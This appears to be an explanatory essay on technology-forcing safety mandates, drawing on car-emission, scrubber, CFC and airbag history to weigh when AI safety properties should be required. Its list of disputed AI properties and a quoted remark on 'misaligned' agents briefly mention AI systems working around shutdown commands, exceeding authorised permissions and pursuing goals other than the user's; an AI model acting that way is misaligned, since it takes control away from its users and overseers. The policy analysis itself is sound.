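# Requiring safety before the technology exists: mandates, markets and AI

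## What it means to require a property a technology does not yet have

A technology-forcing safety rule requires a result that no manufacturer can yet deliver, in the hope that engineers will find a way before the deadline. This is harder than requiring every manufacturer to fit a safer device that is already on sale. American regulators have tried technology-forcing on car exhaust, pesticides and fuel additives. Legislators now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI), because developers cannot yet guarantee several of the properties that legislators would most like AI systems to have.

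The reversing camera is an example of the easier situation, because the regulator knew the device, its price and roughly its benefit before it finished the rule. In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, ruled that by May 2018 every new light vehicle must show its driver a 10-by-20-foot area behind the car within two seconds of going into reverse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Government to require rear-visibility technology in cars* reported that the technology was already available on two-thirds of the 50 top-selling vehicles, and that the U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged many companies were fitting it without being required to, because customers wanted it. NHTSA estimated the cost at $43 to $45 for a car that already had a suitable screen, and expected the technology to save 58 to 69 lives a year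 once every vehicle on the road had it.

In the 1960s, California's regulators began to set future exhaust limits whether or not any technology existed to meet them. Congress wrote this approach into the Clean Air Act of 1970 (Miller and Solomon, 2009). *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) distinguishes innovation, the first commercially successful use of a new technical idea, from diffusion, the spread of something that already exists, which was all the camera rule needed.

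### The vocabulary of mandates

A technology-forcing mandate is a legal requirement, usually with a deadline, that existing technology cannot meet at acceptable cost when the government sets it. Ashford (1993), in *Understanding Technological Responses of Industrial Firms to Environmental Problems*, notes that people sometimes use the phrase more loosely, to mean only making an industry adopt what others already use. McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, gives the example of the 1972 water pollution law. Its sponsors spoke of forcing technology, but in practice it made laggards install better-than-average equipment within five years and the best equipment within ten. Discharges fell a great deal, but because factories met nearly all the early standards by adding existing equipment to the end of the pipe, this success is weak evidence that a deadline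 can produce new technology.

How the government words a rule is a separate question from whether the technology exists. A performance standard sets the result and lets the maker choose the method, while a design standard prescribes a particular device or method. "The driver must be able to see in the dark" is a performance standard, and "the car must have lights" is a design standard. The Mercatus Center takes this pair from a 1988 court case, where it illustrated how little the two differ in practice. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) treats them as ends of a spectrum. A rule that a railway must keep vegetation at least three feet from its track sets a result but leaves the railway little choice of method. The camera rule is similar because it names no device, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear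 Visibility Technology* predicted that nearly every manufacturer would comply with a camera.

A government can force technology by setting a level of performance that no one can yet reach. It can also, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, order firms to adopt a specific technology that experts believe will work once someone perfects it.

A process requirement obliges a firm to test, document, report or submit to audits, without fixing the result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe the food-safety plans that rules issued in 1996 require American meat and poultry plants to keep. The plant lists the hazards at each stage of production, picks the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitors the readings and records what it did when a reading broke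 the limit. Inspectors may examine the plan and the records, but they need not approve the plan in advance. Regulators turned to this method partly because the traditional inspection, which staff called "poke and sniff", misses microbes. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the method suits industries where firms differ widely and regulators find outcomes hard to observe.

A waiver is a legal release from a requirement or deadline, often because the technology does not exist yet. Under the waiver in the 1970 car standards, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not comply. Vinsel calls this provision a safety valve in *Establishing the State of the Art*. Ashford and colleagues discuss a different kind, the innovation waiver, which excuses a firm from the current rule while it develops something new.

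A "best available technology" standard is set at what the best existing equipment can achieve. For a factory that discharges waste water, the EPA picks a model treatment system, calculates a numerical limit from it and lets the factory meet the limit by any method. Ashford and colleagues class this as a diffusion standard. Lee and colleagues observe that it also gives firms little reason to go further, since they generally get no financial reward for research that beats the standard.

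### Why a market may supply too little safety

Such requirements would be unnecessary if buyers paid for all the safety worth having. One reason they may not is that some harms are externalities, which fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller and so are not reflected in the price. Suppose a $200 device on one car prevents $1,000 worth of illness, spread evenly over a city of a million people. The owner would pay $200 for a tenth of a cent's worth of cleaner air, so a sensible, well-informed owner would decline. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* recounts that Phil Myers, president of the American automotive engineers' society, made essentially this case in 1970. Presenting himself as speaking for the industry, Myers argued that individual consumers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market.

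The other reason is that buyers often cannot observe safety before they buy. Shoppers cannot see or smell the bacteria on meat, and neither can trained inspectors. A plant that spends more on hygiene therefore cannot charge more for its meat, and a careless competitor can undercut it. A trusted test or label helps by letting the careful seller prove the difference. NHTSA, for example, added rear visibility to its programme for assessing new cars the year before it issued the camera rule. Labels do much less about an externality, because the buyer who reads the label is not the person who gets hurt. An AI system can involve both problems at once. The company that buys it cannot see how it will behave in rare circumstances, and a failure may harm people who had no part in the sale.

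There is a further difficulty when the safer technology does not exist yet. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins argue in *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* that the market failures of pollution compound those in developing and spreading new technology. A firm that invents a cleaner process pays for the research, but competitors who learn from it get some of the benefit.

Still, many safer products spread without legal pressure. In Ashford's account, a new product usually wins a niche first because it performs better than what it replaces, although it is typically unrefined, and its makers improve it quickly. As the design settles, they turn to the production process and compete on price. Each step brings in buyers who found the earlier version too crude or too expensive. Safety features spread easily this way when they also give buyers something else they want, as a reversing camera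 does by making parking easier. A device that benefits only strangers will not spread this way until it offers buyers some other advantage.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in Britain, gave the standard account of why timing makes technology hard to control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government could change its course easily but cannot predict its effects well. By the time the effects are plain, people have invested in the technology and formed habits around it, and change has become slow and expensive. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

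When the EPA turned to the health effects of airborne lead in the early 1970s, about 90 percent of the gasoline Americans burned was leaded. The agency gave small refiners extra time to comply with its rules. McGarity recounts that this exemption gave rise to a new business of "blenders," who exploited it and did not want leaded fuel to disappear.

Collingridge's own solution was to keep technologies correctable by moving in small steps, preferring flexible designs, and learning fast before mistakes become hard to undo. Technology-forcing takes a different approach. The regulator sets only the required result, so it has to know the harm and have some way of measuring it, but doesn't have to know the remedy. That works reasonably well for smog, which people could see. It works less well when the harm is a forecast, as some of the gravest harms feared from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose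 models at a given time) still are, because the regulator is then guessing about the problem as well as the solution.

### Three ways of not being ready

"The technology isn't ready" can mean that nobody knows how to achieve the required property, that a known technique fails too often, or that a technique works but costs too much. These conditions call for different rules, and arguments about mandates go wrong when people confuse them.

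When no known technique can provide the required property, a government can fund research, phase out the product or set a distant deadline, but it has no good way to calculate the date. In the 1970s the EPA considered banning mirex, a pesticide that the Department of Agriculture sprayed from bombers over hundreds of southern counties to kill fire ants. The only other pesticide registered for fire ants was chlordane, which also faced a possible ban. Lawyers for the EPA and for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, predicted that companies would develop substitutes once the government stopped giving mirex away. The parties agreed on a two-year phase-out, and during that time four companies applied to register substitutes. The EPA was more cautious with chlordane and left it legal for use against termites, because its staff doubted that a replacement would come quickly. McGarity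 thinks this was probably a mistake, given how many people were later exposed through termite treatment. Two pesticides are too few to support a general rule, and finding a new ant poison may be easier than most research problems.

A technology can also work, but unreliably. A catalytic converter cleans exhaust well until the driver fills up with leaded gasoline, which poisons the catalyst. A rule for such a technology has to state the conditions of use and the failure rate the public will tolerate, and someone has to be able to test whether the technology meets that standard. Testing is straightforward for a smokestack with a continuous monitor. For rare catastrophes, Coglianese and colleagues report, regulators cannot measure performance directly and must predict it. If a safeguard fails once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 99 percent chance of showing no failures.

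Excessive cost is the easiest of these conditions to address, though it can still defeat a mandate. The National Academies cite California's 1990 rule on zero-emission vehicles as an example of overreach. Regulators had to scale it back when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. Governments can respond with subsidies, waivers or a gradual schedule. The camera rule, for instance, covered 10 percent of each maker's vehicles in its first year and 40 percent in its second before it covered them all.

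The cost of reducing risk also depends on the technology. Ashford and colleagues plot risk against the cost of reducing it, with one curve for existing technology and another for an innovation. On the new curve, a firm can reach the same level of risk for less money, or a lower level for the same money. An innovation may also cost more than existing technology at today's standard but less at a stricter one. The graph illustrates only what is possible, so a regulator cannot tell from it whether the second curve exists for a particular product.

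Regulators also can't rely on the industry to tell them which condition applies, because a firm facing a large bill has an incentive to call the task impossible. Ashford's review of ten American regulatory cases includes the limits on vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics. When the government proposed the limits, there was substantial doubt that anyone could meet them, but the industry complied by making incremental changes to its processes and using existing technology.

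### The AI properties in dispute, and four views

For AI, the argument concerns properties such as these:

- refusing dangerous requests, for example for help in making a weapon;
- staying within the tasks and permissions that the user has authorised;
- shutting down on command, without working around the command;
- giving true reasons for outputs, meaning the factors that actually produced them and not a plausible story;
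- marking generated content, so that other people can recognise it as machine-made;
- forgetting data, such as one person's records, after training on it.

A performance standard needs a test, and general-purpose AI is hard to test. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) compare it with AI built for a single task, such as scoring loan applications. An evaluator of the loan system can hold back some past cases with known outcomes, run the system on them and count the errors, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so the evaluator has nothing obvious to measure and no limit on what users will ask. Benchmarks use set questions instead, which often do not resemble real use. Wang and colleagues conclude that regulation should target particular uses and their effects rather than the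 model's technical specification. Their disagreement with model-level rules is as much about what a requirement should apply to as about when to impose it.

There are four main views on when to require safety. One is that government should set the requirement and a firm deadline before the technology exists, because firms will develop it only when their sales depend on it. Another is that safer products spread best when they become cheaper or better than their rivals, so policy should help them improve and leave the choice to buyers. A third is that tests that can distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one should come first, and the mandate should be written once they work. The most restrictive view is that nobody should release a product until its maker has shown that it is safe, however long that takes.

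## Set the requirement first: the case from car emissions

The argument for setting a requirement before anyone can meet it starts with companies' incentive to research what buyers will pay for. Carmakers spend heavily on engines that start on cold mornings because buyers notice them, but few buyers notice carbon monoxide. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found no sign that buyers value low emissions, or even know what their own cars emit. Engineers and regulators told them that the technologies that make a car better to drive don't reduce its emissions, so carmakers would cut emissions only if the law required it.

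A carmaker that acted alone would also risk losing customers to cheaper rivals. A rule that applies to every maker removes that risk, since all cars carry a similar added cost, and the company that finds the cheapest way to comply gains an advantage. The rule also creates customers for outside suppliers. Even a chemical company that knows a great deal about catalysts has no reason to design one for cars until carmakers have to buy it.

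Supporters of this view also want a target that existing designs cannot reach. Lee and colleagues argue that established firms resist radical inventions because these make their existing skills less valuable. American carmakers knew engines, so they first tried to cut pollution by adjusting engine parts, and they turned to catalysts only when the limits became too strict to meet this way. Ashford and colleagues concluded from their ten regulatory cases that major innovation seems to require fairly strict regulation.

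Statistical work on strictness is less consistent. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) cites two prominent studies that disagree. Jaffe and Palmer found no correlation between firms' spending on reducing pollution and how much they patented, while Lanjouw and Mody found a correlation with a lag of about two years. Both studies used aggregate data, which can hide what happens in a particular industry. The American car industry is more informative because the law has a date, the limits are numerical and regulators have measured the exhaust ever since.

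### Can regulation pay for itself?

The most optimistic supporters think regulated firms may even end up better off. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed regulation can prompt innovation that offsets the cost of complying, an idea now known as the Porter hypothesis. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) gives two reasons for this. Firms waste more than they realise, and a strict rule makes them look for the waste. If other countries later adopt similar rules, the firms that had to comply first have a head start over foreign competitors.

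Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in the same year that complying usually costs firms far more than they recover through innovation. Supporters of the hypothesis had cited a finding by Jaffe, Peterson and Portney that environmental rules did not seem to harm the competitiveness of American manufacturers. Palmer and her co-authors argued that this was because compliance was only a small part of firms' total costs, and because American rules did not differ enough from those of other major countries to give anyone much of an advantage.

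The idea of hidden savings also has a problem, because a firm should not need a law to make it do something profitable. Porter's supporters answer that real firms overlook opportunities. Some surely do, but a regulator choosing a limit cannot know how many savings firms have missed.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, a requirement can be justified if cleaner air is worth more to the public than it costs to produce, even if carmakers never get their money back. The case for technology-forcing also depends on the requirement producing technology that would otherwise have come much later or not at all.

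### The law of 1970

Carmakers had faced smaller demands throughout the 1960s. The chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit had discovered in 1952 that two components of exhaust, hydrocarbons (largely unburned fuel) and nitrogen oxides, contribute to smog. In 1961 the industry voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device that reduced crankcase fumes, but it did little else by choice. California then set exhaust limits for 1966 models, and the federal government set them for 1968 models. Carmakers met California's limits with engine modifications such as preheating the air and changing the spark timing.

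In Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026), the law professor Ann Carlson recounts that the government accused carmakers of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market. The case ended in an antitrust settlement, so the accusation remains unproven. If it was true, a plausible motive is that once a single device worked, regulators could have required it of every carmaker. Either way, the episode fits the view that carmakers would not compete to make cleaner cars until they had to.

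By 1969 some in the industry thought their work on emissions was finished. That January, Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper titled "We've done the job—What's next?" to the automotive engineers' society. According to *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016), Heinen noted that people in Los Angeles lived at least as long as the national average and questioned whether exhaust was much of a health problem. He estimated that developing technology for further cuts would cost the country $10 billion and expected the cuts to make cars burn more fuel.

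Congress disagreed, and passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with only one vote against. New cars had to emit 90 percent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by 1975 than in 1970, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxide by 1976 than in 1971. The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Because 1970 models already had to meet earlier limits, the new limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about 95 percent below what a car emitted before any controls.

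The car industry warned that the requirements could halt production. Lee Iacocca, then executive vice president of Ford, said that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The manufacturers' association told a Senate subcommittee that its members would have to shut down. Earnest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, later told Congress that if his company had to put catalytic converters on all its 1975 models, production might conceivably stop altogether. These statements appear in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a campaigning collection of industry warnings, so they are probably among the most extreme.

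Carmakers worked on the technology while trying to weaken the law. A federal appeals court ordered William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, to give them another year, and they received easier interim limits for 1975. California then asked for a waiver to set its own 1975 limits, strict enough to make catalysts necessary. The companies argued that catalysts were neither effective nor available. Ruckelshaus granted the waiver in 1973, reasoning that California could keep up the momentum while the rest of the country avoided the risks of introducing catalysts everywhere at once. California was the country's largest car market, so companies had a strong reason to design for it.

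In 1977 Congress postponed the original hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams, effective in 1981. Carmakers had still taken the original deadline seriously, partly because the EPA could not postpone it for long without Congress, whereas the safety regulator could delay its airbag mandate on its own.

The table below gives the federal limits for cars in grams per mile, from Jacobsen and colleagues' history, beside the limits that followed from the 1970 Act.

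| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical emissions before controls (to 1967) | 8.2 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1972–74 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| **Original limits for 1975 and 1976** | **0.41** | **3.4** | **0.4** |
| 1975–76, as enforced | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981–93 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994–96 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

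A 1975 car could therefore emit about four times as much hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide as Congress had first intended. Starkman's warning about converters turned out to be wrong, since carmakers introduced them that year and kept making cars. The broader warnings about the 1970 limits were never tested, because those limits did not take effect on schedule. Carmakers met the hydrocarbon limit five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. The original nitrogen oxide limit did not take effect until 1994, 18 years late.

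### How ready was the catalytic converter?

A catalytic converter passes exhaust over precious metals that make the pollutants react but aren't used up. It turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Engineers had the basic technique by 1959. Eugene Houdry, whose 1930s refining process had made gasoline much easier to produce, built a rudimentary converter in the 1950s after he realised that cars were polluting the air in Los Angeles.

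Houdry's converter could not withstand the leaded gasoline that most Americans used, and nobody had tested it in freezing cold or extreme heat. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, established that converters would last if drivers used unleaded fuel. A carmaker could not have solved the fuel problem alone, because its customers needed unleaded gasoline wherever they drove. In 1974 the EPA issued rules under the Clean Air Act that required unleaded gasoline in new cars with converters. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2019) covers the law's wider development. Johnson reports that the government had to negotiate the switch to unleaded with the oil and car industries, and that none of the three liked the result.

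Congress required something that engineers had already built but could not yet make work on an ordinary car with ordinary fuel. The technology was unreliable and depended on a change in another industry. Because the technology already existed in this early form, the case is weaker evidence for requiring a property that nobody has any idea how to produce.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. They form when fuel burns at very high temperatures, and in the 1960s engineers had often raised the temperature to burn hydrocarbons more completely. Lowering it risked increasing hydrocarbon emissions again. Engineers first tried recirculating exhaust gas through the engine to cool the combustion, but this did not cut nitrogen oxides enough. The oxidation catalysts of 1975 reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Three-way catalysts, which also break nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen, followed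 around 1980.

A three-way catalyst works properly only if the engine burns a carefully controlled mixture of air and fuel, so it also needed sensors and electronic controls. Lobbying may explain part of the delay in the nitrogen oxide limit, but it was also the limit that engineers were furthest from meeting.

Because the law fixed only the result, companies could try different methods. Honda met the 1975 interim limits with a new engine design, and Chrysler met them with an engine that mixed more air with each unit of fuel. General Motors and Ford both used converters, but General Motors put the catalyst on loose pellets and Ford put it on a single block. Johnson argues that the work on exhaust also helped lead to computer-controlled cars, which were more reliable, and that nobody had anticipated this in the 1970s.

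The EPA estimated in 1990 that the new equipment needed to achieve the 90 percent cut had added $746 to the cost of each car. The limits that began in 1994 added roughly another $97. By 2020, according to Jacobsen and colleagues, the average new vehicle emitted half a gram of carbon monoxide per mile, down from 83 grams in the 1960s. Emissions per mile of all three pollutants have fallen by more than 99 percent since federal standards began.

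### What the patents show

Emissions fell after the law, but that does not prove that the law caused the inventions. For evidence, Lee and colleagues searched American patent records by technical category and by keywords such as "catalytic converter" and "exhausts", then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. This left 2,108 successful applications by firms for emission-control patents between 1968 and 1998. They dated each patent by when the firm applied, which is closer to the time of the invention than the grant date.

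They then used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. In simplified form, their model is:

expected patents in year *t* = exp(*a* + *b* × log of earlier compliance cost + *c* × all car patents in year *t* + effect of year *t*)

Compliance cost, the estimated spending on emission-control equipment one or two years earlier, is a proxy for how strict the rules were. If stricter rules led to more patents, *b* should be positive. The count of all car patents controls for periods when the industry was inventing more of everything. The year effects control for anything else that made a particular year unusual.

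The year effects follow the regulatory timetable closely. They are positive and statistically significant in the 1970s and 1990s, when Congress had ordered new cuts, but not in the 1980s, when it ordered none. They peak in 1976 or 1977, before the 1980 and 1981 deadlines, and again in 1992 or 1993, just before the 1994 limits. This timing makes sense because carmakers have to settle their designs several years before a car goes on sale.

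Compliance cost, however, had no significant effect. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the quiet 1980s, which make up about 30 percent of the 31-year period and would pull down the average. That is reasonable, but it means that their chosen measure of regulation did not support their conclusion. The support came instead from the year effects, which also include oil prices, foreign competition and anything else that changed at the same time. The cost estimates could not settle the matter anyway, because they assume that the equipment cost the same every year from 1984 until 1994.

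In their companion paper, Lee and colleagues analysed 2,098 patents from 1970 to 1998 and let the effect of compliance cost on patenting differ between seven periods. The effect was positive and significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, and larger in the earlier period, when the demands were more drastic. Carmakers and suppliers both responded in both periods. The effect was weakly negative in 1978–81, just after Congress had postponed the deadlines. These results are better evidence than the single average, but the data for the early 1970s are limited, and the researchers had to assume that equipment costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972.

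The companion paper also tests part of the Porter hypothesis by comparing the inventiveness of American firms with that of foreign firms selling in the same market. Six American companies patented more in the early 1970s, even after the researchers allowed for foreign patenting, but their advantage disappeared in the 1990s. Lee and colleagues claim support only for a narrow version of the hypothesis, that some kinds of environmental regulation stimulate innovation. They had no evidence on whether the inventions repaid their cost, the point Palmer, Oates and Portney disputed.

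Patents have other limits as evidence. Firms do not patent everything they invent, and a patent on a minor improvement counts as much as one on the three-way catalyst. Patent counts do not measure whether a device worked on the road or what it cost. They also do not distinguish extra research from work by engineers who were moved from other projects that might have produced something more valuable. Exhaust measurements are better evidence of the effect on pollution.

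### Separating the standards from everything else

Jacobsen and colleagues assembled emissions records for vehicles made from 1957 to 2020. To find out how much of the improvement the standards had caused, they compared vehicles that faced different limits at the same time.

Tests of about 1,000 vehicles in five cities allow a comparison between California and the rest of the country under the earliest standards. Emissions were fairly flat before regulation. When California limited hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1966, emissions of both fell in cars sold there, but cars elsewhere did not improve until the federal limits arrived in 1968. Nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, which neither government yet limited, rose slightly.

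Their preferred estimate for this period is an elasticity of 0.8, so a 10 percent lower limit reduces emissions by about 8 percent. For hydrocarbons alone, the same comparison gives a much smaller effect that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although it uses only 30 averages.

Carmakers were already selling cleaner cars in California in 1966, but they waited until 1968 to sell them in other states. This is good evidence that they would not install pollution controls they already had without a legal requirement, but it doesn't show whether a requirement would lead them to invent new ones.

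For models from 1982 to 2000, the researchers compared cars with light trucks, whose limits changed at different times. In 1984, for example, the carbon monoxide limit tightened sharply for trucks but not for cars, and emissions fell sharply only for trucks. If better technology had been enough to cut emissions, carmakers would have used it on both. The researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.86 from millions of inspections of used vehicles in Colorado, and the estimate barely changed when they allowed for fuel-economy rules, fuel prices and fuel content.

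Jacobsen and colleagues found that later models that did well in the official tests were generally also cleaner in use. This matters because Volkswagen programmed cars to detect the test and cheat. Taking the periods together, they conclude that the standards caused between half and all of the decline in emissions per mile.

None of these comparisons covers models from 1972 to 1981, the years that matter most for technology-forcing because carmakers introduced both kinds of catalyst then. The main evidence for that period is that average emissions dropped steeply in 1975, the same year the limits did. The researchers think their estimates apply to standards that are not too far beyond existing technology, and that a demand for a 99.5 percent cut in 1970 would probably have achieved less in proportion.

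They also distinguish an effective policy from a cost-effective one. The standards that applied in the 2000s and 2010s brought benefits worth 10 to 15 times their cost. But a cost-effective policy would cut pollution wherever that is cheapest, and exhaust standards apply almost entirely to new vehicles. In Colorado in 2014, vehicles more than 10 years old produced 70 to 80 percent of the pollution. Stricter standards can add to this problem by raising the price of new cars, which encourages people to keep old ones running.

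The textbook remedy is a tax on each vehicle's emissions, but nobody can measure individual exhausts accurately and cheaply enough to collect it. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest using annual registration fees instead. At present these fees encourage people to keep dirty vehicles. In 2000 an 18-year-old vehicle did about $700 more damage a year than a four-year-old one, but its owner paid $40 less to register it. They estimate that basing fees on damage would bring gains of around $300 billion, though more of the fees would fall on poorer households, which tend to own older vehicles. A technology-forcing rule for new products does not address the older products already in use.

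### Aerosols and smokestacks

Supporters of technology-forcing often cite two successes besides the car. One is the replacement in spray cans of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Lee and colleagues report that after American regulators banned CFC aerosols, companies developed other propellants and a new pumping system, both cheaper than what they replaced. This looks like the kind of hidden saving Porter had in mind. But hand-pumped sprays, such as perfume atomisers, were in use long before the ban, so manufacturers were improving a familiar idea.

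The other is the scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke by bringing the smoke into contact with limestone or a similar material. This technology was older still, and Taylor and colleagues trace its use in London power stations to 1926. American power companies had little reason to buy scrubbers, and through the 1960s they mostly built tall chimneys to spread the smoke, adjusted their operations to the weather or burned fuel with less sulphur.

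The 1970 law and the standards that followed changed this. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from the power company Union Electric and ruled that states could set limits that no commercially feasible technology could yet meet. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to 16 during the decade, and by around 1980 commercial scrubbers could remove about 90 percent of the sulphur.

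Taylor and colleagues conclude that regulation stimulated more invention in this field than government research spending did. They also find that much of the improvement in cost and performance came after power companies had installed scrubbers and learned to run them. This is a strong argument against waiting for a technology to be perfect if it already works in some form, since some of the remaining problems may only become solvable once people are using it.

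## Let price and performance spread safer products

Power companies learned to run scrubbers well only after installing them. People who would leave safety to the market also believe that firms learn most from use, but they conclude that products should reach buyers first and rules should come later, if at all. In their account, buyers avoid products that fail, insurers charge careless firms more, and a company with a safer design gains customers until its competitors copy it. Writing a rule too early can stop this process, because firms that have paid to adopt the required design have little reason to look for a better one.

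The heads of two large technology companies both made this argument about AI on 15 September 2026. One was Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he told a conference in San Francisco, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. According to Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026), he called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one, and said that a company that isn't confident a product is safe should not release it. In July, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he had urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not happened.

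Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a social media post that AI companies already have enough reason to be careful. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, and a misaligned one pursues something other than what the user wants. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he also said companies would face significant liability if their models caused harm. He gave Meta's own agent, Muse, as an example. According to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), Meta delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

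Both men have a commercial interest in avoiding new rules, which is a reason to check their argument against other evidence. Economists have made a more careful version of the same argument.

### The value of waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that applies economics to legal policy, set out that version in comments to the White House's science office. Its central idea is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Firms cannot recover what they spend on complying with a rule, so the money is wasted if the danger turns out to be small. A regulator who waits can write a more precise rule, or decide not to write one.

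Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and completely prevent a hazard that has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a year of ordinary use would show whether it is. Regulating now costs $1 billion either way. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard isn't real. If it is, waiting costs the same $1 billion a year later, plus any harm done in the meantime. On average, waiting is cheaper if a real hazard would do less than $9 billion of harm in that year.

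Waiting to introduce a rule is harder to justify if the harm could be enormous or irreversible, or if a year of use would reveal little, as with a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. Waiting also raises Collingridge's problem, because the rule may be harder to introduce once customers depend on the product.

ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 US law on commercial space flight. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting rules to protect the people on board until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, and Congress has since extended the bar. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this approach with the growth of an industry that now has reusable rockets and private space stations. But the industry also launches satellites and works for governments, so the absence of passenger safety rules can explain only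 part of its growth.

The 2004 law left passengers to decide what risks to take, but the FAA kept its power to license launches, investigate accidents and enforce standards that protect the general public. The law is a favourite example of waiting to regulate, yet it kept regulation for people on the ground, who had not agreed to the risk.

There is better evidence that rules can freeze a design. American car standards assume a human driver, and one requires a foot-operated brake. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving version of its Chevrolet Bolt. NHTSA took 15 months to ask the public for comments, and General Motors withdrew the request in 2020, before the agency had decided. ICLE describes a similar problem with medical software. If a program that looks for tumours in scans improves with experience, each change may need fresh approval. The Food and Drug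 Administration now lets makers describe planned changes in advance.

These are mostly faults of design standards, which ICLE itself recommends replacing with standards for results. The 1970 exhaust limits did not specify what carmakers had to build, so this objection applies much less to them. ICLE also cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost firms more than $1 trillion over a decade, but that cost comes from inconsistency between rules, which can occur whether they come early or late.

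### Airbags: a failed mandate or a slow market?

Supporters of mandates and supporters of markets both cite the airbag as evidence for their view. By 1970 seat belts were available in roughly 80 percent of American vehicles, but only 25 to 30 percent of motorists were known to wear them. NHTSA therefore wanted a "passive restraint", which protects people without any action on their part. That year it issued a version of its Rule 208 that required passive restraints for front seats by July 1973 and for every seat a year later.

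The rule required that a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall come through a head-on crash into a barrier, at up to 30 miles per hour, without specified injuries. In principle any device that passed would do, but John Volpe, the transport secretary, had made it clear to the industry that he meant airbags.

According to Lee and colleagues, General Motors next put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets of the 1973 model year to test them on the road. It then ordered 100,000 sensor systems from a supplier and offered airbags as an option on some Cadillacs, Oldsmobiles and Buicks. From 1974 to 1976 it sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, after which it dropped the option and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

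Ford preferred the interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. The government accepted it in October 1971 as an alternative to passive restraints. The interlock was unpopular, as the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) describes, and Congress responded in 1974 by forbidding NHTSA to require it.

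The airbag rule also had a flawed test. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that the government could demand technology not yet available. But it sent the rule back because NHTSA had described the crash-test dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get the same result.

After that, the requirement changed with almost every administration. In 1976 one transport secretary replaced it with a plan for a voluntary trial, and the next ordered passive restraints from the 1982 model year. NHTSA cancelled that order in 1981. By then carmakers planned to comply in about 99 percent of cars by fitting automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. Most of these belts could easily have been detached permanently. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags instead.

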